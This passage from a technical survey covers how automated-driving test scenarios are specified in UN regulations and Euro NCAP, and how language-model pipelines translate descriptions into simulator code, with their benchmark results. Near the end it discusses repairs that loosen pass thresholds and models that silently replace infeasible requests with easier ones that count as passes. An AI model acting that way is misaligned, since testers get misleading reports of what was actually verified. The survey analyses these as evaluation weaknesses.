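  INITIAL  Ego in R1.lane1 at 25 to 30 m/s
           V1 in R1.lane2 at 15 to 20 m/s, 30 to 50 m ahead of Ego
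  WHEN     distance from Ego to V1 < 25 m
  DO       V1 changes lane right, lasting 2 to 5 s
  RAIN     2.5 to 7.6 mm/h
```

The upper level reads like ordinary English, but its author had to make choices that "a car cuts in closely ahead of the ego vehicle in the rain" leaves open. The sentence pattern has places for the other car's starting lane and relative speed, so the author cannot omit them by accident. "Moderate" refers to a class in the taxonomy. The description no longer fits an overtaking car, but it is still an abstract scenario.

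In 2022, BSI published BSI Flex 1889, a specification for using this sort of structured English to describe abstract scenarios. ISO's draft of a controlled language has a similar aim. The drawback is a limited vocabulary, as with a formal language.

The two levels can also disagree, as the code and the English explanation do in ASAM's cut-in example. A tool that generates one level from the other removes most of this risk. It is less certain whether the upper level helps readers judge a scenario. Structured English did not help the participants in Siu and colleagues' study, but they were judging the combined consequences of several constraints, which is harder than checking whether a description matches the intended cut-in.

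### Numbers in UN test texts

UN Regulation No. 152, which covers automatic emergency braking in cars and vans, describes its tests in prose with numerical values. In the pedestrian test, a dummy crosses at right angles to the car's path at 5 km/h. A car that brakes early never reaches the dummy, so the drafters based the dummy's timing on what would happen without braking. The dummy must move so that a car that kept its speed would hit it with the middle of its front, to within 0.1 m. Testers can therefore set the timing without knowing anything about the system under test.

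The pass criterion is a table of permitted impact speeds, which is more detailed than "avoid a collision". A passenger car approaching a stationary car at 40 km/h must stop in time, but at 60 km/h it may still hit the target at up to 35 km/h. Testers run each test twice and may repeat it once if the car fails one of the runs. The car must meet the requirement in two runs to pass. This rule is not part of any scenario description, but it determines the result when a car passes some runs and fails others.

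UN Regulation No. 157 comes closest to answering what "closely" means in a cut-in. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions and are closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The original version of 2021 went up to 60 km/h, and a later series of amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h. A system must avoid a collision with a slower car that cuts in and holds its speed if the time to collision satisfies

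$$\mathrm{TTC} > \frac{v_{\mathrm{rel}}}{2 \cdot 6\ \mathrm{m/s^2}} + 0.35\ \mathrm{s}$$

Here $v_{\mathrm{rel}}$ is the speed difference. The first term is the previous section's formula for the required braking, solved for the time to collision at 6 m/s². The second term allows 0.35 seconds before the braking takes effect. Multiplying the threshold by the speed difference gives the smallest gap at which the duty applies:

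| Speed difference | Threshold for time to collision | Corresponding gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.77 s | 3.8 m |
| 10 m/s | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
| 20 m/s | 2.02 s | 40.3 m |

This criterion requires the system to avoid a collision in only one of the four cut-ins in the previous section's table, the one with a gap of 10 m and a speed difference of 5 m/s. It does not apply to ASAM's example, in which the other car is faster.

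A formula needs an agreed moment of measurement, and "when the car enters the lane" is too vague. The regulation measures when the outside of the intruding car's front tyre crosses a line 0.3 m beyond the lane marking. The car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. A scenario that gives only a distance and a speed difference omits this condition, which concerns what the sensors could have detected. The cut-in criterion seems settled, since the latest amendments, adopted by the UN working party in September 2026, concern safety management and activation in several territories (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

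Beyond the threshold, where the numerical criteria do not apply, the requirement is again written in prose. The system has to reduce risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. An annex gives guidance on what such a driver can do in a cut-in. One model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, then 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes at up to 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²). A tester can use these numbers to calculate whether the model driver would have crashed.

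The formula defines what the system must do but not which tests to run. For the cut-in test, the regulation requires different times to collision, distances and relative speeds, and cars that accelerate and brake as well as cars at constant speed. The tests must include cut-ins in which a collision is avoidable and others in which it is not. The values are chosen by the technical service, the laboratory that tests on behalf of the approval authority. The regulation thus supplies an abstract scenario with a precise pass criterion, and each laboratory makes it concrete. Two laboratories can therefore run different tests and both comply. This freedom also prevents manufacturers from tuning a system to the test speeds, which they do not know in advance. Researchers have since tried using language models to turn such test descriptions into simulations.

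UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver assistance, where the driver remains responsible, and its wording is looser. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, an automated system must manage all situations reasonably expected in its ODD, while an assistance system can respond to "common scenarios" within its use case. The word "common" is too vague to derive a test from, but the regulation can use it because a human driver is supposed to handle the uncommon scenarios.

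### A rating protocol with tolerances

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, needs results that are comparable across brands and laboratories, so it leaves much less open. In one test from the car-to-car braking protocol it used before its 2026 overhaul, the tested car follows another at 50 km/h and the car in front brakes. The gap is 12 m or 40 m, and the deceleration is 2 m/s² or 6 m/s². The description "the car ahead brakes suddenly" would fit at least the two combinations with a deceleration of 6 m/s².

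Every value has a tolerance. The tested car's speed may be up to 1 km/h too high but not too low, its path may deviate by 5 cm to either side, and the gap may be off by half a metre. If the front car brakes at 6 m/s² from the first instant and the tested car does not brake, a gap of 12 m closes in $\sqrt{2 \cdot 12/6} = 2.0$ seconds. Half a metre more or less changes this by about 0.04 seconds, whereas a 40 m gap would increase it to about 3.7 seconds. The tolerance is therefore small compared with the differences the test is meant to measure, as a repeatable test requires.

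The protocol also specifies details that most scenario authors would never mention. The track must be dry, with no rain or snow, visibility of at least 1 km, wind below 10 m/s and a temperature between 5°C and 40°C. The car in front is a standard soft target, built to look like a car to both cameras and radar.

A Euro NCAP test comes about as close to specification completeness as any published test. Its specification is a long document of prose, tables and drawings, and doesn't use a scenario language. Engineers with years of experience in a narrow class of tests made it this complete by listing the quantities that affect the result and setting limits on each. Those limits also keep the test narrow, so a pass in dry daylight is little evidence of how the car brakes in the rain.

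### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for fully automated driving (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two parallel texts because countries belong to two different treaties. One text, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, is for the parties to the 1998 agreement, including the United States. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, each of these countries is expected to start a process for taking some or all of the regulation into national law, and a country that cannot do so gives its reasons in writing.

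UN Regulation No. 185, which is for countries that approve vehicles under the 1958 agreement, is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect after that unless more than one-fifth of them object.

Both texts take a different approach from Regulation No. 157. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass-fail criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The manufacturer writes the safety case and the authority assesses it.

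Several paragraphs concern scenarios directly. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes them at length. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage and has an interest in a strict reading, but the quoted wording is fairly clear:

- The manufacturer must describe how it identifies and generates scenarios. The method has to draw on data, expert knowledge and random variation, and to cover nominal driving, critical situations that call for prompt action, and failures of the system itself.
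- It must explain how it selects scenarios to give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", with the method, metrics and targets it used. The selection has to include scenarios in which the system must start a fallback response, such as stopping safely.
- The assessor checks whether the results from simulation, test track and public road together support the claims in the safety case. The evidence has to extend to conditions at and beyond the edge of the ODD.

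An annex helps identify scenarios. The drafting papers, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* (2026), gave it the working title "ODD-based Behavioural Competencies and Scenario Identification Approach". The annex describes how other road users behave and how the system should respond, mostly in functional terms with occasional numbers. A late drafting proposal, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, put a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s² beside a response described in words. The number had been in square brackets, which meant the drafters had not yet agreed on it.

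Foretellix presents reasonable coverage as a pass-fail criterion, and an authority can reject a safety case for lack of it. But the quoted paragraphs do not quantify "reasonable". The manufacturer proposes the metric and the target, and the assessor judges whether they are good enough. The rules describe in prose what the manufacturer's set of tests must be like, but they do not specify any particular test. The complete test cases are in the manufacturer's files.

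Authorities also carry out confirmatory tests, so the assessor does not have to rely on those files alone. Under a European Commission proposal for the guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the test scenarios are based on the particular feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. The test scenarios may lie inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it. A city taxi and a motorway lorry will therefore face different confirmatory tests under the same paragraph.

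That variety is the main reason for relying less on fixed tests. Regulation No. 157 could give a formula for cut-ins because it covers one function on one kind of road, whereas the new rules apply to everything from motorway driving to complex city traffic. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who also worked on the two-level languages, describes the approach as technology-neutral and independent of use case. A list of tests short enough to run would miss most of what vehicles under these rules encounter. The EU had already drawn part of this conclusion in its 2022 rules for automated vehicles, whose preamble on EUR-Lex gives the complexity of the systems as the reason for requiring the manufacturer's documentation in addition to tests.

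DGITM (2022) quotes an earlier plan for a UN group to establish a catalogue of scenarios adaptable to all situations on public roads worldwide. Under the adopted rules, each manufacturer instead identifies its own scenarios, though work on shared ones has continued. DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024) discusses what lists of functional scenarios contribute to a safety demonstration, and ISO 34502 offers a systematic set of critical scenarios. In September 2026, the UN working party set up a task force on exchanging scenario information. Shared lists can help a manufacturer notice a situation it forgot, but they do not show whether its tests are sufficient.

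The weakness of the approach is that it depends heavily on wording that authorities may interpret differently, such as the comparison with a careful human driver. Regulation No. 157 specifies reaction times and braking rates for that driver. For the new rules, a proposal for the guidance document treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept, and manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply it (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Two manufacturers may well define the driver differently, and an assessor would then have to decide whether both versions are careful enough.

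The drafters have also found gaps. A British paper from September 2026, in the same index, points out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), Warwick's engineers proposed rewording a passage that treated traffic behaviour as part of the ODD, although an ODD does not define that behaviour. Under the original wording, a manufacturer could have taken an ODD specification as a complete account of the traffic its vehicle would meet. A second phase of drafting, with proposals due by January 2029, is due to cover both the description of ODDs and the safety case.

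## Experiments that translate descriptions into executable scenarios

Writing scenario files by hand is slow. *Text2Scenario* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2025) timed four test engineers, who averaged more than ten minutes per scenario, while a pipeline built around GPT-4 averaged about 55 seconds. Since 2023, researchers have built many such pipelines, in which a language model reads a functional scenario and writes a file that a simulator can run. The pipeline must also fill in whatever the description leaves open, so the experiments are evidence both of how well models read a description and of what they add to it.

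### The translation pipeline

A language model that writes good Python may fail at Scenic because its training data contains very little Scenic code. In *Generating Probabilistic Scenario Programs from Natural Language*, Elmaaroufi, Shankar and colleagues (2024) counted fewer than 30 public examples. When they prompted GPT-3.5-generation models to translate Californian crash reports directly into Scenic, 1% of the programs had correct syntax. Adding examples to the prompt raised this to 11%.

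Researchers therefore split the task into steps. For the sentence "a car cuts in closely ahead of the ego vehicle in the rain", a typical pipeline would work like this:

1. Parse: the model sorts the sentence into components, such as the road, the weather, the ego vehicle, the other road users and the end condition. It has to infer that the road has at least two lanes in the same direction.
2. Retrieve: a search program compares each component with a library of code examples, each labelled with a short description, and returns the closest matches. For the other car, it might return code for "a car changes lane to the right".
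3. Write: the model receives the components, the examples and often some rules of the scenario language, and writes the code. At this point "closely" becomes a number.
4. Compile: the compiler of the scenario language checks the code.
5. Repair: if the compiler reports an error, the message goes back to the model, which tries again.

In one example from Elmaaroufi and colleagues, the language model left out the quotation marks around the name of a truck model. The compiler reported that the name "vehicle" was not defined, and the language model corrected the line. The repair step cannot correct a wrong reading of "closely", because a gap of 5 m and a gap of 50 m both compile.

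With compiler feedback and more elaborate prompts, their system, now known as ScenicNL, produced code with correct syntax 90% of the time. The prompts had the model play three crash-reconstruction experts discussing which objects matter and what the report leaves unknown. *Language Conditioned Traffic Generation* (Tan, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2023) describes an older system, LCTGen, that generated traffic without writing code. A language model turned the text into a compact structured representation and retrieved a matching map, and a second model then generated the vehicles and their movements. One obstacle at the time was the lack of a dataset pairing descriptions with traffic.

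### Snippets, whole programs and components

Pipelines differ most in how they write the scenario file. In Text2Scenario, the language model only chooses from a fixed list of roads, weather types, vehicles and actions, and a conventional program joins the matching stored snippets of OpenSCENARIO code. With GPT-4, 87.31% of 368 scenarios ran without errors, compared with about 67% with GPT-3.5. The pipeline can build scenarios only from its stored snippets, so when the model picked a component outside the list, the file often failed to load.

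A library can also determine what a phrase means. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a cut-in becomes the sequence "accelerate, change lane to the right, cruise, decelerate", which is the overtaking sense of the term, as in ASAM's example.

Writing the whole program at once avoids this limit. In *David vs. Goliath*, Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) gave models a description and the three most similar examples from a collection of Scenic programs, and each model wrote a complete file. But a single mistake anywhere in the file can stop it from running.

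*Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) generates a scenario program in stages. The system first sets the map, the weather and the vehicle models, then writes the spatial relations, the ego vehicle, each other object and the restrictions, in that order. The model writes each new part with the earlier parts in its context, so the code for another car can refer to a lane that the code for the road has already defined. This avoids a common failure of assembled programs, in which each part is valid but the parts do not fit together. Users can also correct the parsed description through a chat interface before the model writes any code. Chat2Scenic has no repair step, and Gao and colleagues list feedback from the simulator as future work.

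### The results of Chat2Scenic

Gao and colleagues tested the system on 123 descriptions: 24 from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public driving benchmark, 47 from US crash and pre-crash data, and 52 from UN Regulations Nos. 152, 157 and 171. Some are awkward to translate. In one crash description, the driver was looking for other vehicles and traffic controls and did not see the pedestrian. A simulator can reproduce the pedestrian's path, but if the system under test drives the car, there is no human driver whose attention the scenario could represent.

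They counted a program as compiled if it also ran in the simulator. For each program that did, a human evaluator compared the road, the traffic signs and signals, temporary changes such as roadworks, the moving objects and the environment with the description. The overall score multiplies the compiled share by the average alignment. Two published methods served as baselines, and all three used Google's Gemini 3 Flash:

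| Method | Compiled | Alignment: roads | Alignment: moving objects | Alignment: average | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat2Scenic (component by component) | 76.42% | 90.65% | 58.16% | 76.12% | 58.17% |
| ChatScene (stored snippets) | 30.08% | 65.03% | 7.52% | 36.68% | 11.03% |
| NL2Scenic (whole program) | 16.26% | 96.15% | 33.33% | 66.77% | 10.86% |

The two baselines, ChatScene and NL2Scenic (the method of Bauerfeind and colleagues), have nearly the same overall score. ChatScene produced more programs that ran, while NL2Scenic's programs matched the descriptions better. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to ChatScene because, according to Bauerfeind and colleagues, its published scenarios use Scenic 2 syntax, whereas Gao and colleagues ran Scenic 3.1.

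For a safety test, the score for moving objects matters more than the average. A cut-in scenario with the correct road but the wrong movement by the other car tests something else. Multiplying the share of scenarios that compiled by the alignment score for moving objects gives about 44%, well below the overall 58%. Other studies show the same weakness. In Text2Scenario, GPT-4 identified the type of road correctly in 95% of cases, but the lengthwise behaviour of other road users (such as braking or yielding) in only 74% and their sideways behaviour in 77%. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a vehicle cuts in "from a lane of static traffic", which implies a queue, but the model sometimes produced a single vehicle.

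Whether the generated code compiles depends heavily on the prompt. Given only the basic task, Gemini 3 Flash produced code that compiled for none of the 123 scenarios. Adding rules of the language to the prompt raised the share that compiled to 12.20%, and fixed worked examples raised it to 47.15%. With step-by-step reasoning and retrieved snippets as well, it reached 76.42%. Adding passages from the Scenic documentation then lowered it to 56.90%. Gao and colleagues think this is because the documentation explains concepts but gives little practical guidance for writing code.

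The headline figure is probably a little too high, because it comes from the best of 12 configurations, which was chosen on the benchmark itself. The choice was based on results from Gemini 3 Flash, which may have favoured that model. Gemini 3 Pro reached 60.16% with the same prompts, and no model from another developer exceeded 15.44%.

### Why intermediate languages help

Generating OpenSCENARIO XML directly is harder still. In *HASCO*, Jelačić, Gu and colleagues had GPT-5 mini translate 40 accident reports, written in eight languages and taken from news sites, legal blogs and police logs, in three ways. In the direct version, the model wrote the XML file itself. In the second, it wrote a Python script that calls a library for producing such files. In the third, it filled in a structured description based on an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things in a scenario and how they relate.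 One program checked the description, for example to confirm that every road user in an event was also on the list of road users, and a conventional program then wrote the XML.

They ran each version with and without a "judge" step, in which they used the model again to compare the generated events with the report and request corrections. Human reviewers rated the results. "Usable" in the table means the core event was right, though some of these scenarios still needed manual corrections.

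| What the model writes | Runs, without judge | Runs, with judge | Usable, without judge | Usable, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSCENARIO XML | 5% | 7.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Python script | 80% | 90% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Structured description | 92.5% | 95% | 37.5% | 57.5% |

The few XML files that ran showed a map on which nothing happened. Other files broke off before the end, referred to vehicle catalogues that did not exist, or used conditions that the simulator did not support. In OpenSCENARIO XML, one overtaking manoeuvre needs consistent positions, speeds and triggers in several places. In the structured description, the model specifies only that a vehicle changes lane at a certain time, and the conventional program calculates the intermediate points.

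A small language also makes it possible to rule out syntax errors while the model is writing. Vargas Rivero, Bock and Menken (2025), in *Agentic Generation of OpenX Files from Natural Language Descriptions*, constrain the model's output with the grammar of an existing intermediate language, stiEF. Such constraints generally block any next word that the grammar does not allow. A parser then exchanges messages with the model until the file is syntactically correct, and an optional second agent does a basic check of the meaning. Ordinary code translates the result into OpenSCENARIO and into OpenDRIVE, ASAM's format for road maps. Vargas Rivero and colleagues add that the intermediate file makes testing and debugging easier. An engineer can read it to find out whether an error arose when the model interpreted the text or when the program wrote the final file.

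Intermediate languages reduce errors of form, but they don't prevent misinterpretation. HASCO's structured description contains a short prose summary of each event, which its translator searches for keywords. If it finds "stop", it sets the vehicle's target speed to zero, so the summary "the truck fails to stop" would make the truck stop. The table shows the drawback of such simplifications. Without the judge, the structured route produced more files that ran than the Python route, but fewer that were usable.

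### Crash reports in an extended Scenic language

*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) presents a pipeline from Macquarie University with some of the highest accuracy figures. It uses reports from CIREN, a US database of 2,538 detailed crash investigations. Each report has a written summary and a sketch, which supplies positions that the summary may omit.

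GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, converts both into an intermediate language that Safa and colleagues call Extended Scenic, which is much simpler than Scenic. A description in this language gives the weather, the road type, and each vehicle's behaviour and position, using position terms such as "front" or "opposite direction". The model then checks its answer against the report, and a template turns the result into a Scenic program.

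For 50 cases, the evaluation compared the model's answers with descriptions that people had written in the same language. The environment and the road were correct in every case, the vehicles in 97% and the violated traffic rules in 98%. These figures measure whether the model chose the same terms as a person, not whether those terms are enough to describe the case. In one of the reports, a driver falls asleep and drifts across the centre line into an oncoming car. The only behaviours named in the published grammar are going forward, turning left and standing still, so a person and a model could agree on "go forward" while both omitting the drift.

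The template replaces fixed values with ranges, such as a speed of 8 to 12 m/s instead of 10 m/s. Safa and colleagues used it to generate 2,000 variants of each scenario and selected 20 representative samples for human rating. Two assessors rated how well each sample matched the original report, on a scale from "No Match" to "Match". For one of the straight-road scenarios and one of the intersections, more than 80% of the ratings were "Match". For the T-intersection, "Match" and "Mostly Match" together made up nearly 90%.

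This is good evidence that the pipeline preserves the layout of common crashes, but weaker evidence about the 2,000 variants, because the researchers chose the samples themselves. They describe agreement between raters as high, but the score they quote comes from an earlier study.

### Silent defaults

Descriptions rarely contain everything a pipeline needs. *PlannerForge* (2026) includes 200 written requests for driving scenarios, and a program sorts the content of each request into five fields. Only 14 requests fill all five, and 111 fill four. The missing field is typically the obstacles or the speed.

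One component of Chat2Scenic looks for a map, the weather and the vehicle models in the description and gives each a confidence score. It uses a default for anything that is missing or scores below 0.6: the map Town05, clear weather at noon, or a Lincoln MKZ. Descriptions that name no town would therefore all run in Town05. The threshold can also discard details that the description does contain. For example, if "the road was slick" scores only 0.5 as a reference to rain, the test runs in clear weather.

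These defaults are silent because the scenario runs normally and nothing in the result shows that a value came from the pipeline. The alignment scores probably don't reveal them either, since an evaluator who compares a sunny scene with a text that doesn't mention the weather has no reason to mark the scene as wrong.

Some defaults change the type of test. Safa and colleagues' pipeline gives a vehicle a speed of 10 m/s if none is stated. If no heading is stated, the vehicle comes from the opposite direction, which they regard as the highest-risk configuration. That heading default may be reasonable for crash reports, but it would be wrong for most cut-ins. Someone describing a cut-in would probably not mention that both cars are travelling the same way, and if the model also left the heading blank, the template would produce an oncoming car.

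Varying a default helps only if the range is wide enough. If both cars in a cut-in get speeds between 8 and 12 m/s, their speeds differ by at most 4 m/s. With a gap of 10 m, the ego vehicle then never has to brake harder than $4^2/(2 \cdot 10) = 0.8$ m/s², so even thousands of these variants would contain no demanding test.

Pipelines can handle missing details more openly. In *Dialogue-based generation of self-driving simulation scenarios using Large Language Models* (2023), the Scenic program can leave them out, and the compiler samples them at random. ScenicNL has the model write a probability distribution for each unknown, which a reader can inspect, though it is still a guess. In one example, the model gave a cyclist a speed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. If the unit is metres per second, as is usual in Scenic, nearly all of these cyclists ride at 29 to 43 km/h, which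 is fast for a cyclist in city traffic.

HASCO's prompt for the structured description tells the model to choose the most defensible option and briefly explain the assumption. Its prompt for the Python script tells the model to make sensible assumptions and not ask questions. Because of this small difference, an engineer can look for the assumptions in the structured file but may not be able to distinguish them from other numbers in the script.

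The Python prompt also requires the model to arrange the timing so that a reported collision always happens. That suits HASCO, which is meant to reconstruct accidents. A system under test must have a chance to avoid the collision, so someone would have to remove one vehicle's script before using the scenario as a test.

Many descriptions also lack a pass criterion. Text2Scenario applies the same general checks to every scenario: collisions, traffic violations and a time limit. *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (2026) describes a pipeline for emergency-braking tests that derives explicit criteria from written requirements. GPT-4o fills in a fixed form with the starting conditions and the criteria, and writes extra code for calculations such as converting a time to collision into a distance. The criteria were the most reliable part of the output, with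 a perfect score on the first attempt when the model reasoned step by step. Emergency braking is a narrow task, so this result may not hold for requirements such as driving carefully.

### How much the scores reveal

Most studies report the share of programs that compile, which is easy to measure. But Bauerfeind and colleagues point out that a Scenic file containing only comments would count as correct by this measure. They also cite earlier work in which 99.9% of the programs written by a small model trained on Scenic compiled, but only 58.7% produced a simulation.

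Their own comparison shows that a model can have a higher success rate but produce worse scenarios. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a very small model, generated simulations for 21 of 30 descriptions, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 15. Qwen's simulations often left out key elements or added unintended ones, whereas Claude's closely resembled the descriptions.

Alignment scores have a different problem, because evaluators can rate only the programs that run. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, the small open model GPT-OSS 20B has an average alignment of 100%, higher than Gemini 3 Flash's, but only one of its programs compiled (0.82% of the scenarios). If the descriptions that are easiest to translate are also the most likely to compile, a weak method is rated mostly on easy cases. The overall score corrects for this by counting every failure as zero.

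Human ratings come closest to measuring whether a scenario has the right meaning, but few exist. ScenicNL averaged 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and use of the language, but the evaluation covered only the easy crash reports, in which a single road user moves. For Text2Scenario, 15 students watched 23 of the 368 scenarios and gave them an average fidelity rating of 0.97 out of 1. That rating is hard to reconcile with the parser's error rate, since it misread about a quarter of the behaviours. The students may have seen an unusually good sample or overlooked errors in the videos.

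A worked example from HASCO shows that specialists can make such mistakes too. A German news report describes a cyclist in Berlin who swerved around a delivery van parked on the cycle lane and was then hit from behind by a lorry. In the scenario from the structured route with the judge, the cyclist runs into the parked van. Jelačić and colleagues nevertheless gave this scenario the top rating and considered it the most faithful version. They also criticized the Python version for inventing a delivery van, although the van is in the report's headline.

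Results from different benchmarks are hard to compare because the texts differ in how much they specify. One description in Bauerfeind and colleagues' test set gives the coordinates of both cars to the millimetre, along with their models, the map, the weather and the time of day. It is close to a concrete scenario in English, so the model has little to add. Bauerfeind and colleagues also built many of the description-code pairs from existing programs and edited some descriptions to match the code, so they knew a correct translation existed, which is not guaranteed for a regulation or a crash report.

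Even on this test set, scores fell steeply as scenarios became more complex. Eleven researchers rated the output of five models, which together earned 67% of the possible points on easy descriptions, 47% on medium ones and 24% on hard ones. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 52.8 out of 100 overall. The human-written reference programs scored 93.8, so the raters did not consider even those perfect matches.

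Newer models write runnable code far more often without help. In *AURORA* (2026), which covers joint simulations of aircraft and ground vehicles, five models that generated the code directly completed between 42% and 82% of the runs. These figures are not directly comparable with Gemini 3 Flash's zero on Gao and colleagues' benchmark, because the task differs from writing Scenic. The specifications from one of the five, GPT-5.5, preserved everything the descriptions asked for, but another model had a higher share of runs that passed a check of what actually happened.

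## Experiments that check whether the scenario that runs is the one described

A scenario can compile and run to the end without the event its description asked for. *AURORA*, the study of joint aircraft and ground-vehicle simulations, therefore measures three properties separately: whether the scenario runs without errors (executability), whether the generated specification keeps what the description asked for (prompt fidelity), and whether the requested events happen during the run (realization).

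Realization can fail even when the other two succeed. Suppose a pipeline turns the cut-in sentence into a scenario in which the ego vehicle approaches at 20 m/s and another car drives 40 m ahead in the next lane at 15 m/s. The other car changes lane when the gap shrinks to 15 m. This is a fair reading of the sentence, and the file has no errors. If the system under test keeps to 20 m/s, the lane change begins after 5 seconds. If the system slows to 15 m/s at the start because of the rain, the gap hardly changes and the other car never changes lane. The failure is silent because the run ends without a collision, and a test that checks only for collisions records a pass.

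The pipeline does not control the ego vehicle, so better translation would not have prevented the mismatch between the scenario described and the one that ran. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* reports this limitation in its own method, which could not fully reproduce its target scenarios because the ego vehicle followed a fixed driving policy.

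The scenario that runs can differ from its description even when that description is a formal specification. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) describes a tool that takes OpenSCENARIO DSL as its input, so it doesn't have to interpret prose. A solver finds a plan that satisfies the specification, a motion planner turns the plan into a simulation, and the tool checks the simulated run against the original specification. *WM-Cov* (2026), which deals with driving simulations produced by a generative model, also counts the conditions requested separately from those that occur in the simulation.

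Checks on the file before the run take less effort but find fewer errors. The pipeline in *PlannerForge* validates the language model's output against a schema (a list of permitted fields and values) and replaces invalid values with defaults or reports an error. The paper lists a wrong traffic density among the mistakes this step catches. But a schema cannot detect a permitted value that contradicts the request, such as "light" when the request was for dense traffic.

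### Silent failures with cars and drones

*AURORA* introduces 200 prompts with 904 annotated requirements. In one prompt, a van closes in on the ego vehicle from 45 m behind, and a drone tracking the van warns the ego vehicle once the van is within 20 m. This scenario is realized only if the van gets that close, the drone keeps up with it, and the warning arrives. The paper's experiments ran 50 of the prompts from start to finish with five language models, using CARLA to simulate the road and AirSim to simulate the drone. Five of the 50 were deliberately infeasible, and another five were borderline.

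When the models wrote simulator code directly, many runs did not complete. The researchers could not automatically check whether the requested events had occurred in the runs that did, because the code did not specify what was supposed to happen.

The models then filled in a typed specification, in which each field accepts only a certain kind of value, such as a distance or a reference to a vehicle in the scene. The specification covers the surroundings, the road users, the drone's mission, the communication links, the events and the conditions for success. It also marks each value as explicit, inferred or default, so a reader can see which ones came from the prompt. A conventional program converts the specification into a graph that links each requirement to the vehicles and parameters it depends on. A fixed executor runs the scenario, so the models write no simulator code.

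With this change, every run completed for all five models. The monitor then showed how little that meant:

| Model | Completed, direct code | Completed, typed specification | Silent failures, typed specification | Silent failures after monitoring and repair | Verified passes after monitoring and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42% | 100% | 42% | 22% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 100% | 58% | 36% | 64% |
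| GPT-5.4-mini | 70% | 100% | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 100% | 34% | 14% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72% | 100% | 38% | 26% | 74% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest completion rate with direct code, and its typed specifications preserved every annotated requirement. It also had the most silent failures, 29 in 50 runs. If the researchers had measured only executability and prompt fidelity, it would have looked like the best of the five models.

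Part of the difficulty is that the model's specification may not fit the simulator's roads. The simulator can place vehicles only on existing lanes, so it may have to move a car some distance from its specified position. A trigger such as "within 20 m" may then be met from the start or be impossible to meet. The system therefore adjusts the triggers after placing the vehicles and checks whether the scenario is feasible before running it. The feasibility check alone raised the share of verified passes for three models and lowered it for two. Checking starting positions cannot establish whether a drone will catch up with a van, because that depends on how both move.

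Monitoring the run and repairing the scenario helped much more, raising verified passes by 10 to 20 percentage points compared with the feasibility check alone. Results improved substantially for patrols, sequences of events and spatial relations, but long chains of conditions remained difficult. The monitor calculates a robustness score for each success condition, as for the cut-in formula, and the graph then narrows down which parameters could be responsible for a failure. A program changes at most five of them, tests the change with a quick motion calculation, and runs the simulation again. If numerical changes are not enough, the language model may revise up to six fields. The median repair took roughly three to four minutes, mostly spent rerunning the simulation.

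### Repairs that change the request

A program can repair a failed scenario by changing what happens or by changing the condition it must meet. If the van never gets closer than 23 m, the program can make the van faster or raise the warning threshold from 20 m to 25 m. Either change lets the scenario pass verification, but only the first preserves the scenario described in the prompt. The repair program penalizes changes to explicit values more heavily than changes to defaults but allows both, and *AURORA* confirms that some repairs relaxed the thresholds.

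According to the paper, the repairs did not broadly reduce prompt fidelity, because all five models had the same fidelity scores with and without repair. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the scores would also match if the researchers had scored the specifications before repairing them. The repair log is more useful because it shows whether a particular pass came from a faster van or a looser threshold.

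Infeasible requests are a related problem, because the language model may reinterpret them as something feasible instead of rejecting them. The completion rates suggest that this happened often. Five of the 50 prompts were infeasible, but the full system stopped at most one scenario per model before the run, and none for three of the models, so most of the infeasible requests must have run in some form. Some may have ended as reported violations, which would be the correct result. A verified pass would mean that the system had replaced the request with an easier one without reporting it.

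If a cut-in at a certain gap and speed is infeasible on a certain road, a safety tester may want to know that and remove it from the plan. The tester will not find out if they receive a similar scenario marked as successful.

### Solving for the motions while the ego vehicle drives

Adapting the other vehicles to the ego vehicle during the run can reduce silent failures. Rong and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and the self-driving company Waabi, do this with a language model and a solver. GPT-5 reads the description and a map, chooses a route for each vehicle, and writes constraints on positions, speeds and times. The solver, Z3, then finds a motion for the other vehicle that satisfies all the constraints. As the ego vehicle moves, Z3 solves them again using that vehicle's new position and speed.

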